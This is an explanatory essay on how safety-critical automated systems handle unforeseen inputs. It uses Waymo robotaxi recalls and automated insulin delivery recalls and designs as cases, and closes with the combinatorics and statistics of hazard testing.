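There were 13 incidents in 38 days during the spring and 11 in 40 days during the autumn, after the June update. The autumn incidents show that the update did not fully fix the problem, but the similar counts do not establish that it had no effect. By autumn, the fleet had grown by about a sixth and Waymo had added freeway service in Miami and Austin. Waymo had also restricted freeway driving for part of the spring period. A fair test would need the number of closures the cars passed in each period and how many they handled correctly.

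Waymo attributed the new incidents to "unusual circumstances", according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. If so, the update may have handled closures like those in Phoenix and the Bay Area but missed other layouts. Or the software may still have recognised closures unreliably in general. Waymo had not found a remedy by the end of November, so it is too early to tell which explanation is right.

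The absence of collisions is only mildly reassuring. If each entry into a closed lane independently had a one-in-ten chance of causing a collision, 11 entries would still cause none about 31 percent of the time.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It cited two incidents, which The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* dates to 5 and 6 November. In the first, three cars entered a construction zone on US Highway 101 near Burlingame. In the second, a car on Interstate 280 tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

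Police call this second situation a traffic break. An officer weaves slowly across all the lanes with lights flashing so that nobody can overtake, which leaves the road ahead empty for clearing debris or dealing with a crash. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes being confused by a traffic break as a newcomer to California but slowing down anyway because a police car was swerving with its lights on. The Waymo car kept trying to pass, and several officers had to block it with their vehicles, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026).

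The DMV said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after the corrections Waymo made following the May incidents. Its order has no end date, and the DMV will consider lifting it only after Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets.

### An officer out of sight

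The other November recall concerned a collision on 8 May 2026, at an intersection where officers were directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* summarises Waymo's account, in which an officer signalled the car to stop and it did. Crossing traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

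A controller chooses its action from the current state, uₜ = π(xₜ). If xₜ contains only what the sensors detect at that moment, an intersection with a hidden officer can produce the same state as an intersection with no officer. The controller then has to choose the same action in both, although the right actions are different. It can tell the cases apart only if the state includes a record that an officer ordered the car to stop.

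Modern driving software normally keeps some memory of earlier observations, but the published summary doesn't describe how Waymo's stored this one. The car may have discarded the order, or kept it and given it too little weight. Uber's software had a similar weakness in Tempe, where it discarded a person's earlier positions each time it changed her label.

A car that remembers the order must also detect when the order has expired. An officer may wave the car on, hand over to a colleague, or get into a patrol car and leave. The car may hit someone if it moves too early, or block an ambulance if it waits too long. Hogan also describes a person without authority waving a car through a red light, and a police diversion leading to a road the car isn't allowed to use. He thinks Waymo will have to meet and solve these cases one at a time, as human drivers do.

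Waymo started sending out its correction in mid-September, about four months after the collision, and finished on 6 November. Until they received it, other cars in the fleet could have met an officer who disappeared behind a lorry. For floods, by contrast, Waymo had restrictions in place on the day of the incident. Keeping cars away from a dangerous situation is usually much quicker than teaching them to handle it, but police can direct traffic at any intersection, so Waymo had no obvious set of roads to avoid.

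### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut across much of San Francisco put many traffic signals out of service. Waymo cars stopped in the streets and added to the congestion. The episode didn't lead to a recall, but a list of situations written for a single car can easily omit the combined effect of many stopped cars on traffic.

Waymo had anticipated dark signals. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's account of the power cut, explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it has understood the scene. Waymo introduced these checks out of caution when its fleet was small.

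The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but so many sent confirmation requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited for answers while traffic built up around them.

A simple calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 20 workers take 30 seconds over each request, so that together they answer 40 a minute. If 30 requests arrive each minute, the workers can keep up. If 60 arrive, the queue grows by 20 every minute, and after ten minutes 200 cars are waiting. A car that joins the queue at that point waits five minutes for an answer. (These numbers are only an illustration; Waymo has not published its staffing for that day.)

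Having cars ask for help is a reasonable precaution when they run into trouble at different times, but a power cut gives hundreds of them the same problem at once. The designers had considered the input each car received, but the help they provided depended on few cars needing it at the same time.

Afterwards Waymo began giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections with less hesitation. It also revised the confirmation checks for its larger fleet. These changes should help in another power cut, though relying less on human checks removes some protection against the software's mistakes. The school-bus case in Austin three weeks later showed that human checks can be wrong too.

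### Fewer crashes per mile

Waymo responds to criticism of these incidents by saying that its cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do. Fortune reported in November 2026, in "Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans", that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Rivers cites a company figure of 95 percent fewer serious crashes.

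The method behind such figures appears in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), an earlier study by Kusano and colleagues, most of them at Waymo. They calculate Waymo's crash rate by dividing the number of crashes it has to report to NHTSA by the miles its cars drove without anyone at the wheel. They calculate the human rate from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drove in the same areas. They count crashes regardless of who caused them, so a crash in which someone rear-ends a robotaxi at a red light counts against Waymo.

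To make the comparison fair, the researchers restrict the raw human figures to similar vehicles and roads, and give more weight to the parts of a city where Waymo drives most. They also correct for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Each adjustment requires judgement. For example, correcting for unreported crashes raises the human rate and so makes Waymo look better, but leaving the correction out would be unfair to Waymo, which has to report even minor crashes.

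The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, since they are part of the traffic that robotaxis might replace. It is suitable for judging whether streets become safer when Waymo takes over some of the driving, but it is a weaker test of whether the cars drive as well as a sober, attentive person in a new car with automatic braking.

I expect these choices to move the figure somewhat, but they seem unlikely to explain all of a difference as large as 82 percent.

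Crash counts can mislead in the other direction. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes California had recorded for 2026 by 19 November. But Waymo runs most of the state's robotaxis, so it would have most of the crashes even if it were the safest company. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, while its crash rate per million miles fell.

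Waymo's cars can have a low average rate of injury crashes and still have recurring trouble with closed lanes. Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the miles that Waymo covered, and Waymo's cars had 180, which is 82 percent fewer. If all 13 of the spring construction-zone incidents had injured someone, and none were in the original count, Waymo's total would rise to 193 and the reduction would still be about 81 percent. Even a very bad record in construction zones would barely change the average, because the cars spend so little time there.

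An injury rate counts only harm that occurred, so it leaves out hazards such as entering a closed lane without hurting anyone or driving past a school bus when no child happens to be in the road. It also covers ordinary traffic, where constant attention and quick braking probably save many people whom a human driver would have hit.

The figures are also better evidence about city streets than about freeways. Waymo had operated driverless cars for years before it opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, and it suspended those rides for part of the following spring.

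Waymo's errors occur in groups, as they did in the Phoenix collisions of 2023. Seven cars entered the same kind of closure on a single day in May. Averages over millions of miles can hide such clusters, though a road crew would notice one immediately.

The injury figures are still relevant to the regulators' decisions. If Waymo's cars prevent many crashes on city streets, taking them off every road because of how they handle closed freeway lanes could cause more injuries than it prevents. California banned the cars from freeways and let them continue elsewhere, which fits the evidence reasonably well.

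Investigations of individual crashes also continue. In January 2026 a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The child reported minor injuries, according to the NTSB. Nobody can tell from an average whether the car should have been going more slowly beside a school, or whether an attentive human would have avoided the child.

### Searching for rare cases in advance

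Besides learning from accidents, Waymo's engineers extend its list by monitoring the fleet for events that lead to no complaint or citation. They found the first known school-bus case this way in September 2025. They also try to build dangerous situations before any car encounters them.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), another paper by Kusano and colleagues, describes how the company assembles such tests. Waymo takes scenarios from records of crashes involving human drivers, from its own driving, and from experts' knowledge of the places where the cars will operate. Engineers can stage some of these on a closed track and run many more in simulation. They can also change a recorded scene, for example so that a cyclist arrives half a second earlier, and see whether the software still avoids a crash.

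Simulations built from recordings are limited because they stay fairly close to what a car has already seen. In February 2026 Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, a simulator that generates scenes and is based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. A world model is a network trained to produce what would plausibly happen next in an environment. Genie 3 was trained on a large, varied collection of video, so it can draw on events that no Waymo car has recorded. Waymo adapted it to produce matching camera images and lidar readings.

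Engineers can control a generated scene in three main ways. They can describe a change in words, such as snow or a different time of day, or rearrange the road layout, the signals and the other road users. They can also change how the simulated car drives, to see what would have happened if, for example, it had pulled out instead of waiting. Waymo's published examples include a tornado, an elephant in the road and a flooded suburban street.

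This makes it much easier to test a rare situation once someone has thought of it. The results apply to real driving only to the extent that the generated sensor data and the simulated behaviour of other road users match reality, which is difficult to check for events with few real recordings. For instance, an image of water can look convincing even if the simulated laser reflections from its surface are wrong.

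Waymo published its simulated flood about two months before one of its cars slowed for real floodwater but still drove into it. The company plainly knew already that streets could flood. To make a simulated flood a useful test, engineers also have to specify how deep the water is, what the car can infer about the depth, and when it should stop.

Waymo told CBS News that it would continue testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. For closed lanes, this means a specialist can take over when a car heads for the wrong side of the cones.

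## Unusual inputs from users of automated insulin delivery

An automated insulin delivery system deals with one person, rather than with strangers on the road as Waymo's cars do. That person wears the system day and night and types numbers into it before meals. Many of the inputs its designers did not expect therefore come from the user.

In type 1 diabetes the pancreas stops producing insulin, the hormone that lets the body's tissues absorb glucose from the blood, so people with it have to take insulin. Too much insulin can kill within hours and too little within days, according to *GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024). Doctors generally want a patient's "time in range", the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), to be at least 70 percent.

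### The insulin loop

A sensor under the skin measures glucose, typically every five minutes. An algorithm estimates how much earlier insulin is still active, predicts future glucose levels, and sets a dose for the pump to deliver. Most systems predict 30 to 60 minutes ahead, according to *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes*. Each dose affects later readings, forming a feedback loop.

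This loop is slow because insulin can take up to six hours to act fully, and nothing can remove it from the body. If a pump delivers too much, it can only stop delivering insulin while the user eats sugar, whereas a car that has steered too far left can steer right.

Feedback alone therefore handles meals poorly, and most commercial systems are "hybrids". They adjust background insulin automatically, but the user has to request a larger dose, called a bolus, before eating, usually by entering the meal's carbohydrates in grams. Lal, Braune and colleagues (2026) add in *Fully closed-loop systems* that users of hybrid systems must also deal with exercise, changes in their sensitivity to insulin, and equipment failures.

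Only part of this software adapts to the user. In Insulet's Omnipod 5, the bolus calculator uses ordinary arithmetic to combine the carbohydrates entered, the latest glucose reading, the active insulin and a few personal settings. A separate feature adjusts insulin delivery using current and predicted glucose. Venugopalan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no automated insulin system then used a deep neural network, although some used simpler statistical methods.

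Beta Bionics' iLet adapts more than most automated insulin delivery systems. According to the company's *iLet Bionic Pancreas System*, it starts from the user's body weight alone, and its three dosing algorithms adjust continuously to the person's needs. Instead of counting carbohydrates, users announce a meal as "usual for me", "more" or "less", and the iLet learns a dose for each kind of announcement.

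### What people enter

People are bad at estimating carbohydrates. In *Carbohydrate Estimation by a Mobile Phone-Based System Versus Self-Estimations of Individuals*, 19 people with type 1 diabetes made 114 estimates and were wrong by an average of 27.9 grams, or 54.8 percent. With an error of 27.9 grams, someone who takes one unit of insulin per 10 grams of carbohydrate would get the dose wrong by almost three units. *Modeling Carbohydrate Counting Error in Type 1 Diabetes Management* describes a common practice of treating errors of up to 10 grams as acceptable.

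The participants guessed too low 60.5 percent of the time, but other studies found mostly overestimates. Meal size may explain some of the disagreement. Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, cite research in which people overestimated 49 percent of small meals and underestimated 64 percent of large ones.

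*Performance of the Omnipod Personalized Model Predictive Control Algorithm* (Buckingham, Christiansen and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of an early Omnipod algorithm against such mistakes. Twelve adults stayed in a hotel under supervision and ate identical breakfasts on two days, once with the normal bolus and once with 130 percent of it. The larger bolus added 1.6 units on average, but over the next four hours the algorithm delivered only 0.4 units less than it did after the normal one. Two people fell below 70 mg/dL after the larger bolus and nobody did after the normal one. The difference was not statistically significant in such a small group, and a 30 percent overdose is mild compared with the errors people make at home.

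The same adults also ate identical lunches with and without a bolus. Their average peak glucose was 180 mg/dL with the bolus and 243 mg/dL without it. When they skipped the bolus, the algorithm delivered 2.9 extra units of insulin, a little over half of the missing 5.2. It could compensate more for a missed dose than for an excessive one because it can always add insulin.

Skipped entries seem to become more common over time. In *Insulin Bolus Patterns in Newly Diagnosed Youth With Type 1 Diabetes*, young users of a hybrid system took 5.5 insulin doses for carbohydrates a day at first and one to two fewer after 48 months. Their time in range also fell. Missed doses probably contributed, but newly diagnosed children often still make some insulin and gradually stop, which would also lower time in range.

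Some users enter food they haven't eaten. Mewes, Wäldchen and colleagues (2022), in *Variability of Glycemic Outcomes and Insulin Requirements Throughout the Menstrual Cycle*, interviewed 12 women who used open-source insulin systems. Many needed more insulin in the second half of their cycle. One had tried changing her settings without success, so she entered "fake carbs" to make the algorithm respond more aggressively. Another used the field for the age of her insulin to record the first day of her period. This is harmless unless a later version of the software uses that field to calculate doses.

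Exercise straight after eating can be dangerous even when the user enters everything correctly. *Personalized Model-Based Design of Human Centric AI enabled CPS* (Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta, 2026) describes someone who reports a meal accurately, takes the recommended dose and then exercises hard. Exercise makes the body more sensitive to insulin, so a dose that suited the meal can cause dangerously low blood sugar.

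Testers can simulate that sequence once they think of it, but they can't simulate every sequence. If a user does one of four things in each half hour (eats, exercises, takes a dose or does nothing), there are about 65,000 possible sequences in four hours and roughly 8 × 10²⁸ in a day. Ngabonziza and colleagues propose learning each user's habits as a Markov chain, which gives the probability of each next action given the current one, and simulating the most likely dangerous sequences. This is a sensible way to use limited computing time, but it is least likely to test things the user has rarely or never done.

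### When an algorithm learns from a false entry

A false entry can affect doses long after the user has forgotten it. Suppose an adaptive system has learned that a usual lunch needs 6 units. After each announced lunch it moves the stored dose a fifth of the way towards the amount that turned out to be necessary. (This rule is only an illustration; the iLet's may differ.)

The user's glucose is high one afternoon, so she announces a lunch she isn't eating to get more insulin. The system records a lunch that needed no insulin and lowers its stored lunch dose from 6 units to 4.8. A second false lunch lowers it to 3.8. Her next real lunch then gets too little insulin and her glucose runs high again, which gives her another reason to announce a false lunch.

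The opposite error can also happen. If someone regularly announces large meals as "less", the system learns to give a large dose for "less" and then gives too much insulin when a meal really is small.

The immediate danger may be greater. According to *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise*, the iLet delivers about 75 percent of the insulin it estimates for a meal right away. In the example, the first false lunch announcement would therefore deliver 4.5 units with no food to offset them.

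Beta Bionics' *Meal Announcements Guide for iLet Bionic Pancreas* tells users not to announce meals to correct high glucose, because doing so could cause low glucose and slow the iLet's learning. The PANTHER Program's *iLet Bionic Pancreas*, an information sheet from a university diabetes centre, gives a similar warning. These are instructions to users, not measurements, so the size of the effects is unclear.

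The iLet doesn't let users give themselves a manual dose, so announcing a meal is their only direct way to ask for more insulin. This restriction may have encouraged people to misuse meal announcements. The system still performs well on average. *Closed-loop systems* reports that in the iLet's main trial, with more than 200 participants aged 6 to 79, iLet users spent 65 percent of the time in range, compared with 54 percent in the control group. That average doesn't show how the iLet performed after false announcements.

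Users sometimes have good reason to enter a false value. The iLet assumes standard-strength insulin, called U100. *Practical considerations for using concentrated U200 insulin in automated insulin delivery systems* advises people who switch to U200, which is twice as strong, to erase everything the iLet has learned and then enter half their body weight. A check that rejected implausible weights could block this workaround.

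Open-source systems do not adapt to meal announcements, according to Lal and colleagues, so fake carbohydrate entries should mainly affect the next few hours. However, some of these systems adjust their estimate of insulin sensitivity using the total daily dose, so the extra insulin could also influence later doses.

### Three recalls over typed numbers

In November 2023 Insulet began the first of three Omnipod 5 recalls over number entry. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put that first recall in its most serious class. FDA's *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error* and *Class 2 Device Recall Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2025) describe the first two recalls, and its *Class 2 Device Recall Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System. Omnipod 5 iOS application* (2025) describes the third.

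| Recall began | App | What the user did | What the app registered | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Android | Typed ".2" without a leading zero | 2 units | 28,919 devices, 2 reported injuries |
| May 2025 | iPhone | Typed "0,1" on a phone set to use decimal commas | 1 unit | 122,823 downloads, about 80,000 active users |
| September 2025 | iPhone | Held down an entry field to magnify it while pressing a digit | The digit twice | 174,013 units |

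Insulet's Android app ignored a decimal point if it was the first character, so ".20" could become 20 units, a hundred times the intended dose. The app showed the wrong number on the calculator and confirmation screens, which probably protected most users. Insulet released a correction in December 2023 and disabled the old version about two weeks later.

That correction didn't help iPhone users whose phones were set to a region that writes decimals with a comma. Insulet first told them to switch their phones to United States settings, the only country where the app was approved, and promised an update that would accept commas. The September problem affected the next major version of the iPhone app and could change personal settings as well as doses. If "8 grams per unit" became "88 grams per unit", for instance, the calculator would recommend far too little insulin.

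Ordinary software, not the adaptive algorithm, caused these errors by turning a correct entry into a wrong number, which the rest of the system treated as what the user wanted. An analyst using failure mode and effects analysis could have listed "the entry field returns the wrong number" without thinking of commas or magnifiers. Testing every way that failure could happen is harder, partly because the region settings and the magnifier are part of the phone.

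### Why a maximum dose is not enough

A maximum dose seems an obvious safeguard. Consider a small child for whom one unit of insulin covers 25 grams of carbohydrate or lowers glucose by 150 mg/dL. These settings are invented, but they show how the limit works. A bolus calculator would use roughly this formula:

dose = carbohydrates ÷ 25 + (glucose − target) ÷ 150 − active insulin

A child's glucose is 150 mg/dL, the target is 120, there is no active insulin and no meal is coming. One unit of insulin lowers this child's glucose by 150 mg/dL, so the right dose is 30 ÷ 150 = 0.2 units. A parent types ".2" and the app registers 2 units.

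The maximum has to allow for the child's largest meals. With glucose at 150, a 60-gram dinner needs 2.4 + 0.2 = 2.6 units, so a parent might set the limit at 3. That limit would block the 20 units that result from ".20" but allow 2 units. The extra 1.8 units is enough to lower glucose by 270 mg/dL, far more than the child's glucose can safely fall. If the background rate is 0.2 units an hour, stopping the pump for four hours withholds only 0.8 units.

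A limit tied to the child's current state could catch the error. Suppose the app questions any dose more than 0.5 units above the formula's result. With no meal, it would question anything above 0.7 units, including the mistaken dose of 2 units. Before a 45-gram meal, the formula gives 2 units, so the app would accept that dose. A fixed limit cannot distinguish these cases, because a dose of 2 units is correct before the meal but dangerous without it.

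The state-based limit depends on accurate entries. If a duplicated digit turns 5 grams into 55, the formula recommends 2.4 units and the limit rises with it. The app could avoid this by checking doses only against sensor readings and active insulin, but it would then also flag most ordinary meal doses, because glucose hasn't risen yet when people take insulin before eating. Users would soon learn to dismiss the warnings.

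### Reasonably foreseeable misuse

ISO 14971, the international risk-management standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as intended use. Such misuse is use that the manufacturer did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour, including slips and deliberate workarounds. The manufacturer identifies the hazards that could follow and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It should then reduce the risk, first by trying to make the design itself safe, then by adding protective measures such as limits and alarms, and then by providing warnings and training.

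Typing ".2" for 0.2 units is not misuse. Missing a wrong number on a confirmation screen is a predictable slip, especially for someone who has pressed the same button hundreds of times. Announcing false meals is also foreseeable, since Beta Bionics warns against it. But a warning is the weakest remedy, and to follow this one, a person with worryingly high glucose has to leave the only available control alone.

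Which inputs designers can foresee depends on who uses the device and where. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* lists "uncontrolled real-life situations" among the safety concerns for dosing algorithms and recommends tailoring design requirements to the target population, environment and treatment target. A team that has interviewed users, as Mewes and colleagues did, can foresee more of these inputs than a team that relies only on its own manual.

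### Removing the meal entry

Removing the carbohydrate field prevents users from misjudging, mistyping or inventing an entry, but the system then has to infer meals from rising glucose.

Lal and colleagues describe two human trials of this approach with AndroidAPS, an open-source system. In one, Pancreas4ALL, 16 adolescents at a camp used the system for three days in each of three modes: entering carbohydrates, announcing meals without amounts, and announcing nothing. Average time in range was between 79.9 and 83.3 percent in all three modes, but the trial was too small and short to detect modest differences.

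In CLOSE-IT, a longer trial, adults used the system with meal announcements for 12 weeks, and the researchers then randomly assigned half of them to stop announcing meals for another 12. In preliminary results, those who stopped spent 66 percent of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 69 percent for those who continued. The adjusted difference was 2.2 percentage points, small enough to meet the trial's standard for "not meaningfully worse". The trial excluded people on low-carbohydrate diets. As of January 2026, regulators had not cleared any commercial system for use without meal announcements.

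Mosquera-Lopez and colleagues trained a neural network to detect meals, using simulated data from 199 virtual people, and tested it in a trial that 13 people completed. It detected 83.3 percent of 24 unannounced meals, after 25.9 minutes on average. Compared with an algorithm that only reacted to glucose, it reduced time with glucose above 180 mg/dL by 10.8 percentage points. The system was not yet fully automated, because a person had to confirm each dose the app recommended.

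The network also raised four false alarms. One came after a participant ate sugar to treat low glucose, which the network classified as a meal. More insulin at that point could push glucose dangerously low. The researchers plan to switch off detection after a user reports eating sugar for a low, but this would again rely on a manual entry that people can forget.

*On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 69 studies of meal-detection algorithms. The median algorithm detected 88 percent of meals, usually after 25 to 40 minutes, but much of the evidence came from simulation.

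Simplifying meal entry can worsen glucose control. *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* describes a trial of another system, the MiniMed 780G, in which adolescents who chose between three preset meal sizes spent 73.5 percent of the time in range, compared with 80.3 percent for those who counted carbohydrates. The preset sizes may still be the better option for a teenager who would otherwise enter nothing.

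### Planning for a set of possible meals

Another design also does without meal entries but prepares for food before glucose rises. Paoletti, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Data-Driven Robust Control for Type 1 Diabetes Under Meal and Exercise Uncertainties*, learn from past records which meals and exercise are plausible at each time of day. They call this range an uncertainty set, U. Their controller then solves:

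minimise over insulin doses [ maximise over behaviour in U ( Σ glucose error + β Σ (change in dose)² ) ]

For each possible insulin plan, the controller finds the behaviour in U that would produce the worst result, then chooses the plan whose worst result is least bad. The glucose error is the squared distance from the target, doubled below the target because lows are more dangerous. The β term penalises abrupt changes in dose. The controller carries out the start of the plan and then recalculates with new readings.

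All the results come from simulation. When meals were within the expected range, or an hour late, virtual patients' glucose stayed between about 70 and 200 mg/dL more than 97 percent of the time. Meals outside the expected range caused some high glucose. In a test with irregular timing and very large meals, the controller kept glucose in range 87.6 percent of the time, against 80.6 percent for a comparison controller, but glucose was also below 70 mg/dL more often (3.1 percent of the time against 1.6). The comparison controller represented a hybrid system whose user never announced a meal, so the test doesn't show that robust control works better than a hybrid system used properly.

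The uncertainty set comes with a statistical guarantee. In an experiment based on a US dietary survey, Paoletti and colleagues chose settings that gave at least 80 percent confidence that constraints satisfied throughout the set would hold at least 80 percent of the time. The guarantee assumes that future days resemble the recorded ones, which may not be true during a religious fast or a week of wedding meals.

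Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Safety Tube*, offer a stronger guarantee with a controller that isn't learned. They prove that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL for every patient and meal within stated bounds, provided several conditions hold. One of them is:

(κ₁ − p − Δ)(G_max + G_b) > D_max

The left side is the weakest insulin effect guaranteed when glucose reaches its upper limit. κ₁ is the insulin action the controller commands, p and Δ allow for errors in achieving and estimating that action, and G_max + G_b is the glucose limit. D_max is the fastest rate at which any permitted meal can raise glucose. If a meal raises glucose faster than D_max, the proof no longer applies.

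In 300 simulations on the three-equation model used for the proof, glucose stayed in range 100 percent of the time. On a more detailed simulator with 13 equations, six virtual patients averaged 93.4 percent of the time in range on days with three meals. Their glucose never fell below 70 mg/dL, but it did exceed 180. The proof covers only the three-equation model, and even the detailed simulator is simpler than a human body.

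### A checked limit around a neural network

GlucOS, the system that Venugopalan and colleagues built, lets a neural network predict meals and dose early, but limits how far it can depart from a simple controller that responds only to measured glucose and recorded insulin. Every five minutes, both propose a dose. The software totals the difference between the insulin the network has given over the past three hours and what the simple controller would have given. If the difference is within the limit, the pump delivers the network's dose. Otherwise, the software brings the dose back to the limit.

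The allowance lets the network deliver up to three hours of background insulin in advance, or three units for someone who needs one unit an hour. If the network predicts a meal that never comes, the body's own glucose production should use up the extra insulin over the next three hours. Glucose may still go low during that time, but the error cannot keep growing.

The researchers tested the limit on 21 virtual people by multiplying the network's doses by ten. Without the limit, time in range fell from 88.4 percent to zero, and the overdoses would probably have been fatal. With the limit, time in range was 78.2 percent. In normal operation, the limit lowered the network's average time in range only slightly, from 88.4 to 86.8 percent, while the simple controller alone averaged 82.5 percent.

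The evidence from people is much more limited. One person used the full system. During a week with the neural network, his glucose had no readings below 70 mg/dL and was in range 97.2 percent of the time, compared with 96.3 percent on the simple controller. Six students used only the system's warnings of approaching low glucose. Their average time below 70 mg/dL fell from 2.7 to 1.6 percent over two months, though there was no control group.

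GlucOS also compares the observed fall in glucose with the fall it would expect from the insulin delivered. If glucose drops at least 30 mg/dL an hour faster than expected, the pump stops, and after two hours the user has to take over. Over 90 days, this check was active 9 percent of the time for the one full user. The researchers reviewed one week with him and found that exercise had caused all five long episodes. The check can therefore respond to exercise after a meal without anyone reporting the exercise, although insulin already in the body keeps lowering glucose.

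A mistyped dose could get past most of these protections. The allowance applies to the network's doses, and the researchers did not test it on doses a user enters. Another check makes sure the pump receives the dose the app ordered, but if the user typed 2 units instead of 0.2, the app would order 2. The comparison with expected glucose would also include those 2 units, so a steep fall would look normal. The low-glucose warning could still alert the user in time to eat something.

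Venugopalan and colleagues also translated the dosing code into a language that lets a computer check proofs about the code, and found nine bugs. The core algorithms were correct, but there were bugs in less prominent parts, such as user settings, that interacted with the core in subtle ways.

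## Counting road situations and test miles

Waymo and Insulet added hazards to their lists after something had gone wrong. A more ambitious developer might try to list every hazard in advance and test each one, or drive enough miles before release to encounter any the list had missed. For road vehicles, we can estimate roughly how close each plan would come to succeeding.

### An inventory of the road

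In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) list the factors they had found relevant in their work on autonomous vehicles. The list has about 50 entries under four headings: the operational design domain, the objects and events a car must respond to, the car's own manoeuvres, and its faults and limitations. Most entries cover several things. For example, one includes street festivals, funeral processions, farm equipment and endangered species, and the entry on dirty sensors includes smashed insects.

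The inventory also includes several situations that later caused trouble for Waymo (floods, construction crews and civilians directing traffic), but listing a situation doesn't determine how a car should handle it.

Koopman and Fratrik expect their list to be incomplete. They add that a car could handle every item on it and still be unsafe, because some combinations of items are dangerous even when the car can handle each one alone. They want developers either to make the car handle each combination or to exclude that combination from the operational design domain. They warn against dismissing combinations as unlikely. A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week will encounter a once-in-10-million-miles combination about every five weeks.

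### Combinations and pairs

Suppose a team reduces its list to 20 yes-or-no conditions, such as rain, darkness, worn lane markings and a cyclist nearby. Each condition doubles the number of combinations, giving 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. At one minute per simulation, a thousand computers could run them all in less than a day. With 40 conditions there are about 1.1 trillion combinations, and the same computers would need around 2,100 years. Real conditions also vary by degree, like the depth of water, so the true number is even larger.

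Testers can try to cover every pair of conditions instead. Twenty conditions form 190 pairs, and each pair has four possible settings (both present, both absent, or either one present without the other), which makes 760 settings in total. Each test covers 190 of them, one for each pair, so testers need relatively few tests.

Eight tests are enough to cover every pair of values for 20 conditions, each either present or absent. In one test, every condition is absent. The team makes each condition present in exactly four of the other seven tests, choosing a different set of four for each condition. There are 35 such sets, which is enough for 20 conditions. Any two sets of four out of seven overlap, so any two conditions occur together at least once. Because the sets differ, each condition also occurs without the other. Forty conditions have 3,120 pairs of values, and nine tests can cover them.

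If the car passes all eight tests, the team knows that no pair of values on its list causes a failure every time it occurs. The tests can easily miss a failure that needs four conditions at once, because they cover at most half of the 77,520 ways to choose four of the 20 conditions and set each to present or absent.

Waymo's collision at the police-controlled intersection required at least three conditions: the officer's order, the traffic that hid the officer, and the obstruction. The sequence of these conditions also mattered, but a table that records only whether each was present would not show it.

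The team can also choose the wrong conditions. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes a person with a hand on a pole that carries a stop sign. If the pole is permanent, the car should stop, let the person cross and then drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding up the sign, the car should stay where it is until the worker turns the sign to "slow". A checklist with entries for "pedestrian", "pole" and "stop sign" would record the same combination both times, unless the team already knew to add an entry for whether the pole is fixed in the ground.

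### Three divided by the number of miles

Driving on public roads avoids some of these problems, because test cars encounter combinations nobody wrote down, as often as they occur in real traffic, but the cars have to drive a long way.

Let F be the chance of a failure in any one mile, and assume that miles are independent of each other. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − F)ⁿ, which for small F is very close to e^(−Fn). A team with a clean record wants to rule out values of F that would have made such a record unlikely. With the usual threshold of 5 percent, it solves:

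e^(−Fn) = 0.05

Fn = −ln 0.05 = 2.996

F ≈ 3/n

A test of n miles without a failure gives a 95 percent upper confidence bound of about 3/n on the failure rate per mile. If the true rate were higher, at least 95 percent of tests of that length would have a failure.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this reasoning to road deaths. The United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that autonomous cars have no higher a death rate, a developer needs 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

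If one death occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate takes more miles than putting an upper bound on it. With x deaths, the 95 percent margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the estimate, so an estimate accurate to within 20 percent needs 96 deaths. At the human death rate, the same 100 cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years.

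Injuries are much more common than deaths. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet matches the human rate. But no real fleet is likely to have a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide sufficient evidence about deaths or injuries.

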